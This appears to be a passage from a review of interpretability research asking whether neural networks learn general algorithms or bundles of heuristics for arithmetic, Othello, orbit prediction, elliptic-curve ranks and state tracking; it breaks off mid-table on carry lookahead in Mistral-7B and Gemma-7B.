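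That conclusion fits the first layer well, but it is less clear that the two kinds of network do the same thing from start to finish. Zhong and colleagues found that their fixed-attention network's scores depended strongly on the distance between *a* and *b*, as the Pizza formula predicts, while the other network's scores showed no such pattern.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also treats the two as one method, but describes it in terms of remainders. In the Pizza network, the activity of one group of neurons followed a wave that repeats 15 times over the 59 numbers, or about every four. A neuron in this group that is strongly active for some number is also active for the numbers four above and four below it, so the group represents something like a remainder after division by four. Several of these approximate remainders are enough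 to identify the answer, much as the Chinese remainder theorem identifies a number from its exact remainders. So even in a network that only does modular addition, a single neuron can look very much like one of Nikankin and colleagues' modulo heuristics.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, claim that three language models use circles to add, which isn't an obvious method because ordinary addition doesn't wrap around. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

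The researchers first studied how GPT-J represents single numbers. After the first layer, its vectors for the numbers from 0 to 360 contained strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. The period-2 wave vanished when the researchers added one more number to the range, so this analysis was somewhat fragile, but later tests showed that the model does use that wave. For the numbers from 0 to 99, the vectors also moved roughly along a line as the numbers increased. The period-10 wave traces a circle, and combining that circle with the line makes a helix, like the thread of a screw, on which adding ten leads back to the same side, one turn higher.

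Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore approximated each number's vector with nine quantities: the number itself, and a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They included 100 partly because the model showed a strong wave at that period and partly because people write numbers in base ten.

To find out whether the model uses the helix, they ran it on a sum such as 21 + 59 and replaced the vector at the first number with the helix approximation for 36. They then measured how much the logit of 95 rose. As a baseline, they used the nine principal components, the nine directions along which the model's vectors vary most. These should preserve a lot of information about the number without assuming any circles. They repeated the test on five other tasks:

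| Task | Real vector | Helix | Nine principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| *a* − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| *a* divided by 5, whole part | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Remainder of *a* after division by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| *x* − *a* = 0, find *x* | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

(The numbers are average increases in the right answer's logit in GPT-J, at the layer where each method did best.)

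For addition, the helix achieved 86% of the effect of the real vector. It also beat the baseline for subtraction and for odd and even numbers, but not for the other three tasks. The failure on one of those three is the most surprising, because the model only has to repeat the number it has just read. The helix must leave out something about numbers that GPT-J uses elsewhere, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that there is probably more structure to find.

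The controls for addition are fairly convincing. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers also worked for the other 20%. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit anything. Erasing the helix from the model's vectors did about as much damage as erasing the vectors entirely.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" suggests that models use circles because adding on a number line would require extreme precision. In GPT-J, a straight-line fit explained 99.7% of the variation in the numbers' positions along such a line. But adding two numbers along that line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for answers up to 100, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time.

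### Building the sum in GPT-J

The helix for a single number shows how the model represents numbers, but not how it adds them. To study addition, Kantamneni and Tegmark looked at the last position in the prompt, where the model has to produce the answer. A helix for the sum, *a* + *b*, fitted the vectors there very well. At some layers, its nine quantities did better than 27 principal components.

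In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for *a* and *b* to the last position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for *a* + *b*, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. Attention plays a small part, and 20 of the model's 448 heads provide over 80% of its effect.

GPT-J still answered 80% of prompts correctly when Kantamneni and Tegmark left 4,587 of its neurons (about 1%) unchanged and fixed the rest at their average values. They modeled the input to each of these 4,587 neurons as a combination of linear terms and waves in *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*, using the same four periods. Replacing the real inputs with these formulas preserved roughly 75% of the performance. The formulas depended mainly on the waves in *a* and *b* in layers 14 to 18, and more on the waves in *a* + *b* from layer 19 on, as you would expect if the earlier neurons compute the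 sum and the later ones use it.

But Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that turns one into the other, which they suppose uses the identity for cos(*a* + *b*). This gap is significant because the identity requires multiplication, which distinguishes the Clock from the Pizza. A neuron that receives a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b* has the same kind of input as the neurons that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found in networks computing with discs. So the neuron results don't establish that GPT-J's method is a Clock.

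The evidence was also weaker for Llama3.1-8B, the best of the three models at addition. Its vectors for *a* and *b* fitted the helix, but the helix for the sum explained much less of what happened at the last position. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama3.1-8B probably uses modified algorithms, perhaps because its feed-forward layers are designed differently and can multiply two signals directly. They note that the neurons Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B don't resemble those in GPT-J. The two accounts are therefore partly based on different models.

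### Rough size and last digit

Two other studies found that language models handle the rough size of an answer separately from its last digit. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on sums of numbers up to 260, until it got 99.7% of new sums right. They broke each layer's contribution to the logits into waves. For 15 + 93 = 108, one feed-forward layer favored all even numbers, while other layers favored numbers close to 108.

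Zhou and colleagues then filtered out either the slow waves or the fast ones, which have periods of about ten or less. Removing the slow waves from the feed-forward layers cut accuracy to 35.9%. The model was typically off by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Removing the fast waves from the attention layers cut accuracy to 78.4%, and the errors were smaller than 6. Accuracy stayed at 99.1% without the slow waves in attention and at 98.1% without the fast waves in the feed-forward layers. Attention therefore does more of the arithmetic in this model than in GPT-J, where the feed-forward layers do most of it.

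The waves came from the model's training on ordinary text. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL only on sums, starting from random weights, it learned no fast waves. It reached 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. The smaller GPT-2 reached only 54% this way. It reached 100% in all five training runs when they gave it the number vectors of a model trained on text and started everything else from random weights.

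Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59 without assuming that it uses waves. They approximated the model's feed-forward layers with a large set of "features", components that each respond to a recognizable pattern, and followed how the features influence one another. To see what a feature does when the model adds, they plotted its activity for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

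In the rough-size path, a feature for adding something near 57 leads to a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which leads to a feature for a sum near 92. In the last-digit path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to a feature that works like a table entry, 6 + 9 → 5, which supports every answer ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92 is 95. This method works only if the rough estimate is within about five of the right answer.

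The 6 + 9 entry was also active in text that contains no sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year of publication, 1995. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume, gives 1995, so the last digit follows from 6 + 9. When the researchers replaced the entry with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This small rule is evidently quite general in one sense, since it works wherever the model has to add numbers ending in 6 and 9, whatever the text is about.

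The model's explanation that it had carried the 1 doesn't match these features. The researchers also traced the answer in that conversation and found the same rough-size and last-digit features as for the bare sum, although the trace could have missed a carry.

### Are the waves heuristics?

For many neurons, the two accounts describe the same thing in different words. A wave with a period of 2 that peaks at odd numbers is a parity rule, and one with a period of 10 that peaks at 5, 15 and 25 is a last-digit rule. A neuron that activates only near the top of a period-100 wave centered on 95 could easily look like a range heuristic covering 80 to 110. The total score in the dial example is likewise a sum of votes.

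Anthropic's researchers similarly regard their features as high- and low-precision versions of the trigonometric method, though they also found features that don't fit it, such as ones for numbers that start with particular digits. They describe the model as using several heuristics in parallel, not one coherent procedure. They also say their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation.

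The translation also fails for some of Nikankin and colleagues' neurons. One neuron responds to subtractions with results from 150 to 180, but a pure period-100 wave would respond just as strongly to results from 50 to 80 and from 250 to 280. With operands up to 300, only a third of the subtractions in these three bands have a result from 150 to 180, well short of the 60% overlap that Nikankin and colleagues required. The neuron must therefore also receive information about overall size. The neuron for results divisible by 8 is harder to explain, because no combination of waves with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 can pick out the multiples of 8. Either Llama3-8B has waves that aren't in the helix, or some of its rules aren't waves.

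The best argument for a single algorithm is that GPT-J seems to represent the sum first, in the same format as the two operands, and then derive the answer from it. In a pure bundle, neurons could support the right answer directly, without the model ever representing the sum. An intermediate result that the answer depends on is one of the three marks of a general algorithm. This is a weak example, though, because the sum is already the whole answer in another form, whereas a carry is a partial result that a further step has to use.

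The order of events also doesn't show how the model got the sum. On the period-10 circle, the sum of 36 and 59 lies at 180°. A rotation would put it there, but so would looking up 6 + 9 in a table and writing the resulting 5 at its usual place on the circle. Patching in a different number can't distinguish the two methods, since both would return the new sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore have good evidence that the models store numbers on a helix and that GPT-J's answers depend on it, but much less evidence that any of the models adds by rotation.

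The models' wrong answers fit both a general algorithm and a bundle of heuristics. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Kantamneni and Tegmark first suspected that the model was failing to carry, but the operands' last digits did not add up to ten or more especially often when the answer was 10 too low. They prefer the explanation that the logits have a strong period of 10, which makes 85 and 105 the most likely wrong answers when the correct answer is 95. Zhou and colleagues found that the errors of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were all multiples of 10. But a bundle of heuristics would make the same mistakes whenever its rules for the last digit worked and its rules for the answer's size were slightly off.

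### Numbers longer than one token

Mathematically, the Clock is a general algorithm. Its dials have periods of 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each additional digit requires one more dial, and the same multiplication works on all of them. The required precision doesn't increase, because once the dials with shorter periods have determined the lower digits, only ten candidates remain on the next dial, 36° apart. In a bundle, by contrast, the number of size rules multiplies with each digit.

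However, a trained network has only the dials it has learned. In GPT-J, the main direction in the number vectors has a sharp break at 100, which suggests that the model represents three-digit numbers differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark give this as one reason they studied only two-digit operands. So they haven't shown that the same helix continues past 99, even for numbers that fit in a single token.

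Both accounts therefore predict that accuracy will fall when numbers grow beyond those seen in training. They differ on how much more training the model should need to recover. A model that really rotates should need only a new dial for each digit, which it could learn from a modest number of examples because the operation stays the same. It should then also handle pairs of numbers it has never seen together. A model with a bundle would have to learn new size rules over the whole new range, and it would keep failing on cases the examples didn't cover.

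Numbers that span several tokens are a further problem because the model has to combine the tokens into one position on each dial before it can add. Kantamneni and Tegmark expect digit-by-digit models such as Gemma 2 9B to need additional algorithms for this. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Kantamneni says that models probably combine several algorithms even for short numbers.

Alternatively, a model could add token by token, with a dial of period 1,000 for each group of three digits. This would need a carry between the groups, but the dial doesn't record whether it has completed a full turn. For 999 + 2, it stops at 1, the same place as for 0 + 1. A separate mechanism would have to detect the full turn and pass a carry to the next group. Neither Kantamneni and Tegmark nor Nikankin and colleagues had reason to look for such a mechanism, because they studied single-token answers.

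## Are heuristic bundles found outside arithmetic?

Arithmetic is an awkward test for language models because their tokens often combine digits that column addition needs separately. Researchers have also examined networks that learned tasks without this problem: a board game, planetary orbits, a question from number theory, and tracking shuffled objects. Some of these networks rely on narrow local rules, while others use something much closer to a general algorithm.

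### Othello, square by square

Othello-GPT is a transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters, trained on random legal games of Othello. Two players take turns placing pieces on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's pieces between the new piece and another of the player's own. The trapped pieces then change sides. The network receives a list of moves, such as C3, C4, D5, and has to predict which moves are legal next without being given the board or the rules.

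Even so, linear probes at layer 6 can classify each square as blank, the opponent's, or that of the player about to move. When researchers edited the activations so that the probes output a different board, the network switched to moves legal on that board. The board is therefore an intermediate result that the answer depends on, which is one of the three marks of a general algorithm.

That leaves open how the network works out the board and how it gets from the board to the legal moves. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), a LessWrong post, jylin04 and colleagues describe a rule they found in the first two layers. If someone plays A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, the network shifts its estimates for B4, C4 and D4 toward "theirs". This is a reasonable guess, since a new piece often captures the pieces next to it, but the rule also applies when it shouldn't, and the network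 then needs more layers to reach the right board. Across many games, the network's estimates for individual squares went up and down from layer to layer, as you would expect if it were adding up many unreliable rules.

The evidence is more systematic for legal moves. Each legal move requires an empty square, then a straight line of opposing pieces, then one of the player's own. From a corner, the line can run in three directions and contain one to six opposing pieces, which gives 18 of the 1,036 patterns on the whole board.

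The researchers compared these patterns with the activity of single neurons on 60,000 board positions. They scored each neuron with F1, which is high only if the neuron is active on nearly all positions that contain its patterns and on few others. They found 610 neurons with a score above 0.99, each for a group of patterns that make the same move legal. Such neurons in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of the patterns. When the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.9 and also counted neurons not limited to a single move, coverage rose to 90.6%.

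Switching off one of these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by an average of 1.5%, and changed the probability of other moves by only 0.03%. In the last layer, switching off a neuron raised the probability of its move by 15%, so these neurons normally lower the probability of their moves. The researchers suggest that this is because the training games consist of random legal moves. The best prediction then gives every legal move the same probability, and the network has to lower the probability of moves that earlier layers have made too likely.

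Some neurons respond mainly to the number of moves played, which is also a useful clue because nobody can reach a corner in the first few moves.

This looks very much like a heuristic bundle, but jylin04 and colleagues call their post an interim report and say they can't rule out a succinct algorithm working alongside the rules. They also worry that the network is too large for the task. A network of the same size can learn chess, a far more complex game, so this one had plenty of room to store separate rules for each square.

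The network's design may also have made it hard to learn anything other than heuristics. The obvious way to track a game is to update the board after each move, which can take 60 steps in a row, but the network has only eight layers. It also can't feed the board it computed for an earlier move back into its first layers. In a comment on the post, one reader argued that combining many partly reliable rules may be close to the best that a transformer of this shape can do.

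The network's top prediction is an illegal move about 0.01% of the time, whereas a simple Othello program would never make one. The researchers suggest checking whether these mistakes occur in rare positions that the network's rules handle badly.

### Orbits without gravity

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which allowed him to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applied to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits also learns Newton's law.

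They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the next position in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as

F = G × *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them, and G is a constant. A model that already used this law should need few examples to learn the new task. But after seeing 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, the model predicted the rest poorly.

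Vafa and colleagues also trained the model to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems, then searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A comparison model given the true masses and positions led to Newton's law in every sample.

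The orbits may not contain enough information to determine the force, because the force depends on the planet's mass, while the planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly does. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the model two of the true forces from each test system. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with masses drawn from the same range, and the formula was still wrong.

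Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model learned piecemeal heuristics. Their evidence for this is weaker than the evidence from the neurons in Othello-GPT, because their experiments show what the model learns from further training, not how it predicts orbits. A model could predict orbits with a single procedure that doesn't help it calculate forces.

The researchers ran a similar test on Othello. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained models on 100 labeled examples at a time. If a model bases its labels on the board, it should give the same label to two lists of moves that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer that had first learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.703, and one that had not scored 0.708. The transformer that had first learned to predict moves was also worse at telling different boards apart, scoring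 0.624 against the other's 0.843.

This seems to conflict with the finding that probes can read the board from Othello-GPT. The two results are compatible if a network represents the board only precisely enough to choose legal moves. Vafa and colleagues found some support for this when they trained models to write out the whole board. The models often got squares wrong but produced a board with exactly the same legal moves as the true board.

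Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the orbit result on how Vafa and colleagues presented the data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each axis into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token instead of supplying coordinates as numbers, so the model had to learn which intervals were next to each other. A linear probe could recover the coordinates from the model's token vectors with an R² of only 0.86, which is too rough for calculating distances.

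Liu and colleagues therefore trained transformers on the coordinates themselves, adding noise to make the models more robust. They then varied the number of past positions that a model could see and used probes to look for two kinds of quantity:

| Past positions visible | Force (R²) | Measurements of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

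They conclude that models with a short memory compute forces, as Newton did, and models with a long memory fit an ellipse, as Kepler did. The models with a longer memory also predicted future positions more accurately.

If this is right, a model that fails to learn the law of gravity hasn't necessarily learned a bundle of heuristics. Fitting an ellipse to a planet's past positions and continuing along it is a single procedure that works for every planet in the dataset. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a model that computes forces would cope with situations very different from its training data.

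### Quantities that a network holds but doesn't use

Liu and colleagues relied on linear probes, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Probes can detect information that the output doesn't use, as they did in networks that Darade and Thorat trained to extract one digit of a number. Probes could read the rounded quotient at the position of the token for the requested digit, but the only information the output used from that position was which digit the prompt asked for. The number and the base reached the output mostly by separate routes.

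Darade and Thorat also tested when the networks use that position by preventing the answer positions from reading it in certain layers. Accuracy was 99.75% with layers 4 to 9 blocked, 91% with layers 2 to 9 blocked, and 35% with layers 1 to 9 blocked. The networks therefore get most of what they need from that position in the first two layers, although the quotient is easiest to read in later layers.

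Darade and Thorat point out that a transformer applies the same feed-forward weights at every position, which may explain why a network would calculate a quotient there and not pass it on. A calculation that is useful where the network forms its answer will also run at other positions, where its results may go unused.

The orbit models could hold unused quantities in the same way. A probe recovered forces with an R² of about 0.9 even from the model that supposedly fits ellipses. This is not very surprising, because the sun's pull in Liu and colleagues' data depends only on the planet's position, which the model receives as an input. A better test would be to change the force inside the model and check whether the predicted path bends accordingly. Othello-GPT's internal board has passed such a test, but the forces and ellipses have not yet.

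### A rule of thumb for elliptic curves

*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (Konda, 2026) studies a network that rediscovered what mathematicians call a heuristic. Here the word does not mean a narrow rule like those in Othello-GPT.

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*. A curve of rank 0 has finitely many solutions in fractions, and a curve of rank 1 or higher has infinitely many. The rank is hard to calculate directly, but there is indirect evidence for it. For each prime *p*, mathematicians can count the solutions in arithmetic modulo *p*. They then record a number called the trace, *a_p*, which is *p* + 1 minus the count. The Mestre–Nagao sum combines these traces into an estimate:

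S = (1 / log B) × the sum, over primes *p* below B, of *a_p* × log(*p*) / *p*

The sum leaves out the few primes at which the curve has bad reduction. When B is large, S should be close to ½ for curves of rank 0 and −½ for curves of rank 1.

Konda trained 50 small transformers to predict from a curve's first 128 traces whether its rank is 0 or 1. The dataset contained 62,298 curves, and on average the networks classified 98.7% of rank-0 curves and 99.5% of rank-1 curves correctly. Many test curves had the same traces as a curve in the training data, so the networks could have memorized some answers. But the network Konda examined in detail was also right on 98.9% of the test curves that had no such duplicate or other known relative in the training data.

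Konda found that a separately trained classifier could tell the ranks apart using only 20 of the 512 neurons in that network's last feed-forward layer. The classifier scored 0.992, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Konda then worked out how strongly each neuron's input depended on each trace. For three of the five most informative neurons, the weights closely matched log(*p*) / *p* (the correlation between their rank orders was at least 0.997). These three neurons compute roughly the same sum on different scales. Most of the 20 neurons are active when the curve has rank 0, and their inactivity pushes the network toward predicting rank 1.

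The network applies one formula to every curve, and the neurons don't divide the curves or the primes between them, so this is not a heuristic bundle in the sense that Othello-GPT's pattern neurons are. The formula is a heuristic only because it can give the wrong answer. Finding many neurons that each support an answer is not enough to identify a bundle, because they may all be computing the same thing.

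This account has gaps. The network's own output weights achieved only 0.956 with the same 20 neurons, and its ten largest output weights belonged to neurons outside this group, so the network must also use other neurons to reach its full accuracy. Konda also used only curves with a conductor (a measure of a curve's arithmetic complexity) of up to 10,000. Estimates of this kind settle more slowly for larger conductors, so 128 traces may not be enough for those curves.

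Konda also found that the network's attention was a poor indicator of which traces it used. The network attended most to the traces for the primes 11 and 13, but patching the trace for 31 had the largest effect, and 11 wasn't among the ten most influential positions.

### Combining shuffles

The best evidence for general algorithms comes from tasks that a transformer can solve in a few rounds of parallel computation. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), Li, Guo and Andreas trained language models to predict where each object in a fixed set ends up after a series of rearrangements, as in a game with three cups.

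A person would probably update the positions after every shuffle. Models of different sizes, designs and kinds of earlier training consistently learned one of two other methods. One of these, which Li, Guo and Andreas call the associative algorithm, works because two shuffles in a row are equivalent to a single shuffle. For example, swapping the first two cups and then the last two has the same effect as one rearrangement of all three. A model can therefore combine neighboring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Eight shuffles become four, then two, then one, which takes three rounds instead of eight steps.

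This has all three marks of a general algorithm. It uses the same operation in every round, each round depends on the results of the one before, and it works for any number of shuffles if there are enough layers. A real model has a fixed number of layers, so it can complete only a limited number of rounds.

The other method adds a heuristic to the associative method, which shows that a network can use a heuristic and an algorithm together. Any shuffle is equivalent to either an even or an odd number of swaps, and the model can easily work out whether the whole series is even or odd. With three cups, an even number of swaps can produce only three of the six possible arrangements, and an odd number can produce only the other three. Parity therefore rules out half of the answers, and the model uses the associative method to pick the right one from the rest.

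Othello also requires a network to track how a series of moves changes a position, but its moves are harder to combine. Two shuffles of the same cups combine into a single shuffle, whereas the combined effect of two Othello moves depends on which pieces were on the board beforehand, so it can't be stored as compactly. This may be why Othello-GPT learned local rules, although nobody has tested this explanation by changing only that feature of the task.

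### Extracting programs from networks

If a network has learned a general algorithm, it should be possible to write it down. Huang and colleagues tried to do this in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026). RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to what transformers can do, such as collecting information from selected positions.

A short program can work on strings of any length. For example, to decide whether a string contains more *a*'s than *b*'s, a network can give each *a* the value 1 and each *b* the value −1, use attention to average the values, and check whether the result is positive. The program is the same for ten letters and ten thousand, although a real network may struggle to detect a very small average.

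Earlier researchers had conjectured that transformers trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones if a short RASP program can solve the task. If the conjecture holds because the networks learn such programs, it should be possible to recover them. Huang and colleagues developed a method for doing this automatically and applied it to small transformers trained on formal problems. It often produced a short, readable program that behaved the same way as the network.

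The program is more direct evidence of an algorithm than a high test score, because anyone can read it and work out what it will do on inputs of any length. But the evidence comes from small networks and artificial problems. It also comes from networks that work on longer inputs, so it doesn't show how often training produces such networks.

### Could heuristics be all there is?

*The Heuristics Hypothesis*, part of a 2024 LessWrong post, takes a stronger view than any of these studies. It argues that heuristics are a good model of everything that neural networks compute, and defines a heuristic as a simple, local and interpretable function that a network learns from its training data and whose output later layers can use. On this view, networks cope with new situations by combining heuristics in ways that didn't occur in training. The post also suggests, less confidently, that learning more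 heuristics and more ways to combine them could be enough to produce transformative AI.

The evidence for this view includes the arithmetic neurons in Llama3-8B and the Othello study. But the author admits that researchers find simple rules more easily than complex structures, so the evidence probably overstates how common simple rules are.

The main objection is that some planning and search is more than a collection of heuristics. The author doesn't deny that networks plan or search, but claims that they use heuristics to do it. This dispute is hard to settle for Leela, a chess program. Researchers have found signs that its network looks several moves ahead, but it might do so with a general method or with many rules for familiar sequences of moves. The author isn't sure which, and thinks heuristics could describe the network in either case.

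One reader defended the reply with results on shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. GPT-4 was especially good at decoding shifts of 13, by far the most common in online text. This looks like a memorized rule. But the model was also better at short shifts than their frequency would suggest, as if it moved through the alphabet one letter at a time and sometimes made a mistake. The reader took this as evidence of a noisy general procedure. The post's author replied that the model might have a heuristic for moving one letter forward and a limited ability to repeat it.

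These two descriptions are almost the same. Column addition repeats one simple step, and the author accepted that such a set of heuristics might count as an algorithm. If a heuristic can be any simple function, and heuristics can feed into one another without restriction, every algorithm is made of heuristics. *The Heuristics Hypothesis* acknowledges that a large enough bag could reproduce any computation.

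The author defended the hypothesis by saying it still predicts that people will be able to understand the pieces. Another reader objected that this doesn't follow, because a computer is hard to understand even though the logic gates it's made of are easy. The reader suggested stricter definitions that could turn out to be false, for example that each heuristic depends on fewer than five others in the layers below. The author preferred to gather more evidence before committing to such limits.

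### What would separate a large bundle from an algorithm?

Looking at neurons one by one can't show whether a network has learned a bundle of heuristics or a general algorithm, because a general algorithm can also look like a bundle when the network carries it out in parallel. A reader of the Othello post made this point with a circuit for addition.

Column addition normally passes the carry from one column to the next, but a parallel circuit can work out every carry at once. A column receives a carry if the digits in some column to its right add up to ten or more and the digits in every column between them add up to nine. The circuit can have a separate component for each combination. For example, one component would be active only if the digits in the second column add up to at least ten and those in the third and fourth columns each add up to nine. Someone who found this component in a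 network could easily mistake it for a narrow heuristic.

The difference is in how fast the number of components grows. Adding two fifty-digit numbers requires 1,275 of these checks, but it would require about 3 × 10^98 size rules of the kind used to add 36 and 59. The checks also follow a single pattern, so a short program could list them for numbers of any length. The reader proposed defining an algorithm this way, as a finite description that produces the right circuit for every size of input.

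By this definition, even Othello-GPT's pattern neurons could be part of an algorithm, because all 1,036 patterns follow from one sentence about trapping a line of opposing pieces. But the researchers knew that sentence before they looked at the network, and being able to describe the patterns briefly doesn't show that training found them through a shared rule. The network may have learned each pattern from separate examples.

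Withholding some of the patterns could help distinguish these possibilities. Researchers could remove from the training data every game in which a player could capture exactly five pieces along the top edge by playing in the corner, then test the network on positions where only this capture makes the corner legal. The network would tend to reject the move if it had learned each pattern separately, but should accept it if it had learned something that applies to lines in general.

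One withheld pattern wouldn't be enough, because a neuron for captures of four or six pieces might also respond to five. The researchers would need to withhold many kinds of line in different parts of the board. They could also use the rules they had found to predict which positions the network would get wrong, and check those predictions on new games. As a related test, jylin04 and colleagues planned to rebuild Othello-GPT by hand from its rules. If the rebuilt network made the same rare mistakes as the original, that would be strong evidence that the rules fully explain how the original plays.

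## Why do heuristic solutions fail on larger or harder instances?

The size rules for 36 + 59 fail on larger numbers because they stop at 99. Other solutions apply to inputs of any length but still fail on long ones. A rule may use too little of the input, small errors may add up over many steps, or attention may spread over too many items. The last two problems also affect networks that have learned a general algorithm.

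### A rule that looks two columns back

In column addition, the carry into a column can depend on every column to its right. In 999 + 1, the leading 1 in 1,000 comes from a carry that starts in the units and passes through two columns that each add up to 9.

Suppose a network uses a shortcut that works out each carry from only the next two columns to the right. If the nearer column adds up to 10 or more, there is a carry, and if it adds up to 8 or less, there isn't. If it adds up to exactly 9, the shortcut predicts a carry when the farther column adds up to 10 or more. If both columns add up to 9, the shortcut defaults to no carry.

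With random numbers from 000 to 999, this rule can get only the thousands digit wrong, because the other digits have at most two columns to their right. It makes a mistake when the hundreds and the tens both add up to 9 and the units add up to 10 or more. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 10 add up to 9 and 45 add up to 10 or more, so

chance of a mistake = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.0045

and the rule gets 99.55% of the sums right.

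With fifty-digit numbers, the same mistake can happen at 48 of the answer's 51 digits. The chance that a column receives a carry is also slightly higher, because the carry may come from further away. That chance, *q*, satisfies *q* = 0.45 + 0.1*q*, so *q* = 0.5. Each of the 48 digits is therefore wrong about 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5% of the time, and the expected number of wrong digits is 48 × 0.005 = 0.24. Some mistakes occur together in the same sum, so about 80% of fifty-digit sums are entirely correct, compared with about 10% of five-hundred-digit sums.

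The rule is hardly less accurate per digit on longer sums, but it has more chances to fail. Looking at a third column would remove nine tenths of the mistakes on random numbers, so the rule would seem almost perfect in an ordinary test, but it would still fail on 9,999 + 1. When the two-column rule adds 1 to a number made of fifty nines, it returns 47 nines followed by three zeros.

This shortcut is a single rule, not a bundle. Like a general algorithm, it repeats the same step in every column.

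### Carries in small transformers

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, found this rule in a one-layer transformer trained to add five-digit numbers. The network writes its answer from left to right, so it needs each carry before it has written the digits further right.

For each digit of the answer, one attention head adds the digits in that column. A second checks whether the column to its right adds up to 9, at least 10, or neither. A third checks whether the column after that produces a carry. This gives 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations, and Quirke and Barez think the feed-forward layer stores the correct digit for each one, although they didn't test this. The network could add 45 + 55 but was unreliable on 445 + 555, even though its training data included extra examples of long carries.

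A follow-up, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024), describes the original network as looking only one column back. It reports that the network answers 555 + 446 with 0901, whereas the first paper's rule, which looks two columns back, would give 0001. But the follow-up also puts the network's accuracy at 99%, which fits the first paper better, because on random five-digit sums a two-column rule would be right 98.7% of the time and a one-column rule only about 83%.

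Training one-layer networks on more examples of long carries made them learn faster but no more accurately. Adding a second layer improved accuracy. Quirke and colleagues found that their deeper networks classify each column by its digit sum as producing a carry (10 or more), not producing one (8 or less), or uncertain (exactly 9). An uncertain column then takes its status from the column to its right. In 555 + 448, the units column produces a carry and the other two are uncertain, so the carry passes through both and the answer starts with 1.

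Of the 46 networks, 29 made fewer than ten mistakes per million problems. In the four examined most closely, changing the activations that determine a carry changed only the digit that depends on that carry. Transformers therefore don't inevitably learn methods that work on only a limited range of problems. But each network worked with numbers of one fixed length, and the accurate ones handled at most 13 digits, so these results don't show whether the method extends to longer numbers.

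*Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024) also found that in two-layer networks, the first layer mostly adds the digits in each column, and the second determines which columns receive a carry and adds it.

### One digit of lookahead

Large language models have the same problem with carries when they write an answer from left to right. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, studied Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write one digit per token. They propose that these models predict each carry from only the next column to the right and choose at random if that column doesn't determine it.

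They tested this on sums with different kinds of carry, using 100 sums of each kind. For the first digit of the answer, the results included:

| Example | Tens column adds up to | Rule predicts | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 231 + 124 | 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 252 + 163 | 11 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| 256 + 142 | 9, with no carry from the units | 50% | 71% | 86% |
| 246 + 155 | 9, with a carry from the units | 50% | 77% | 81% |

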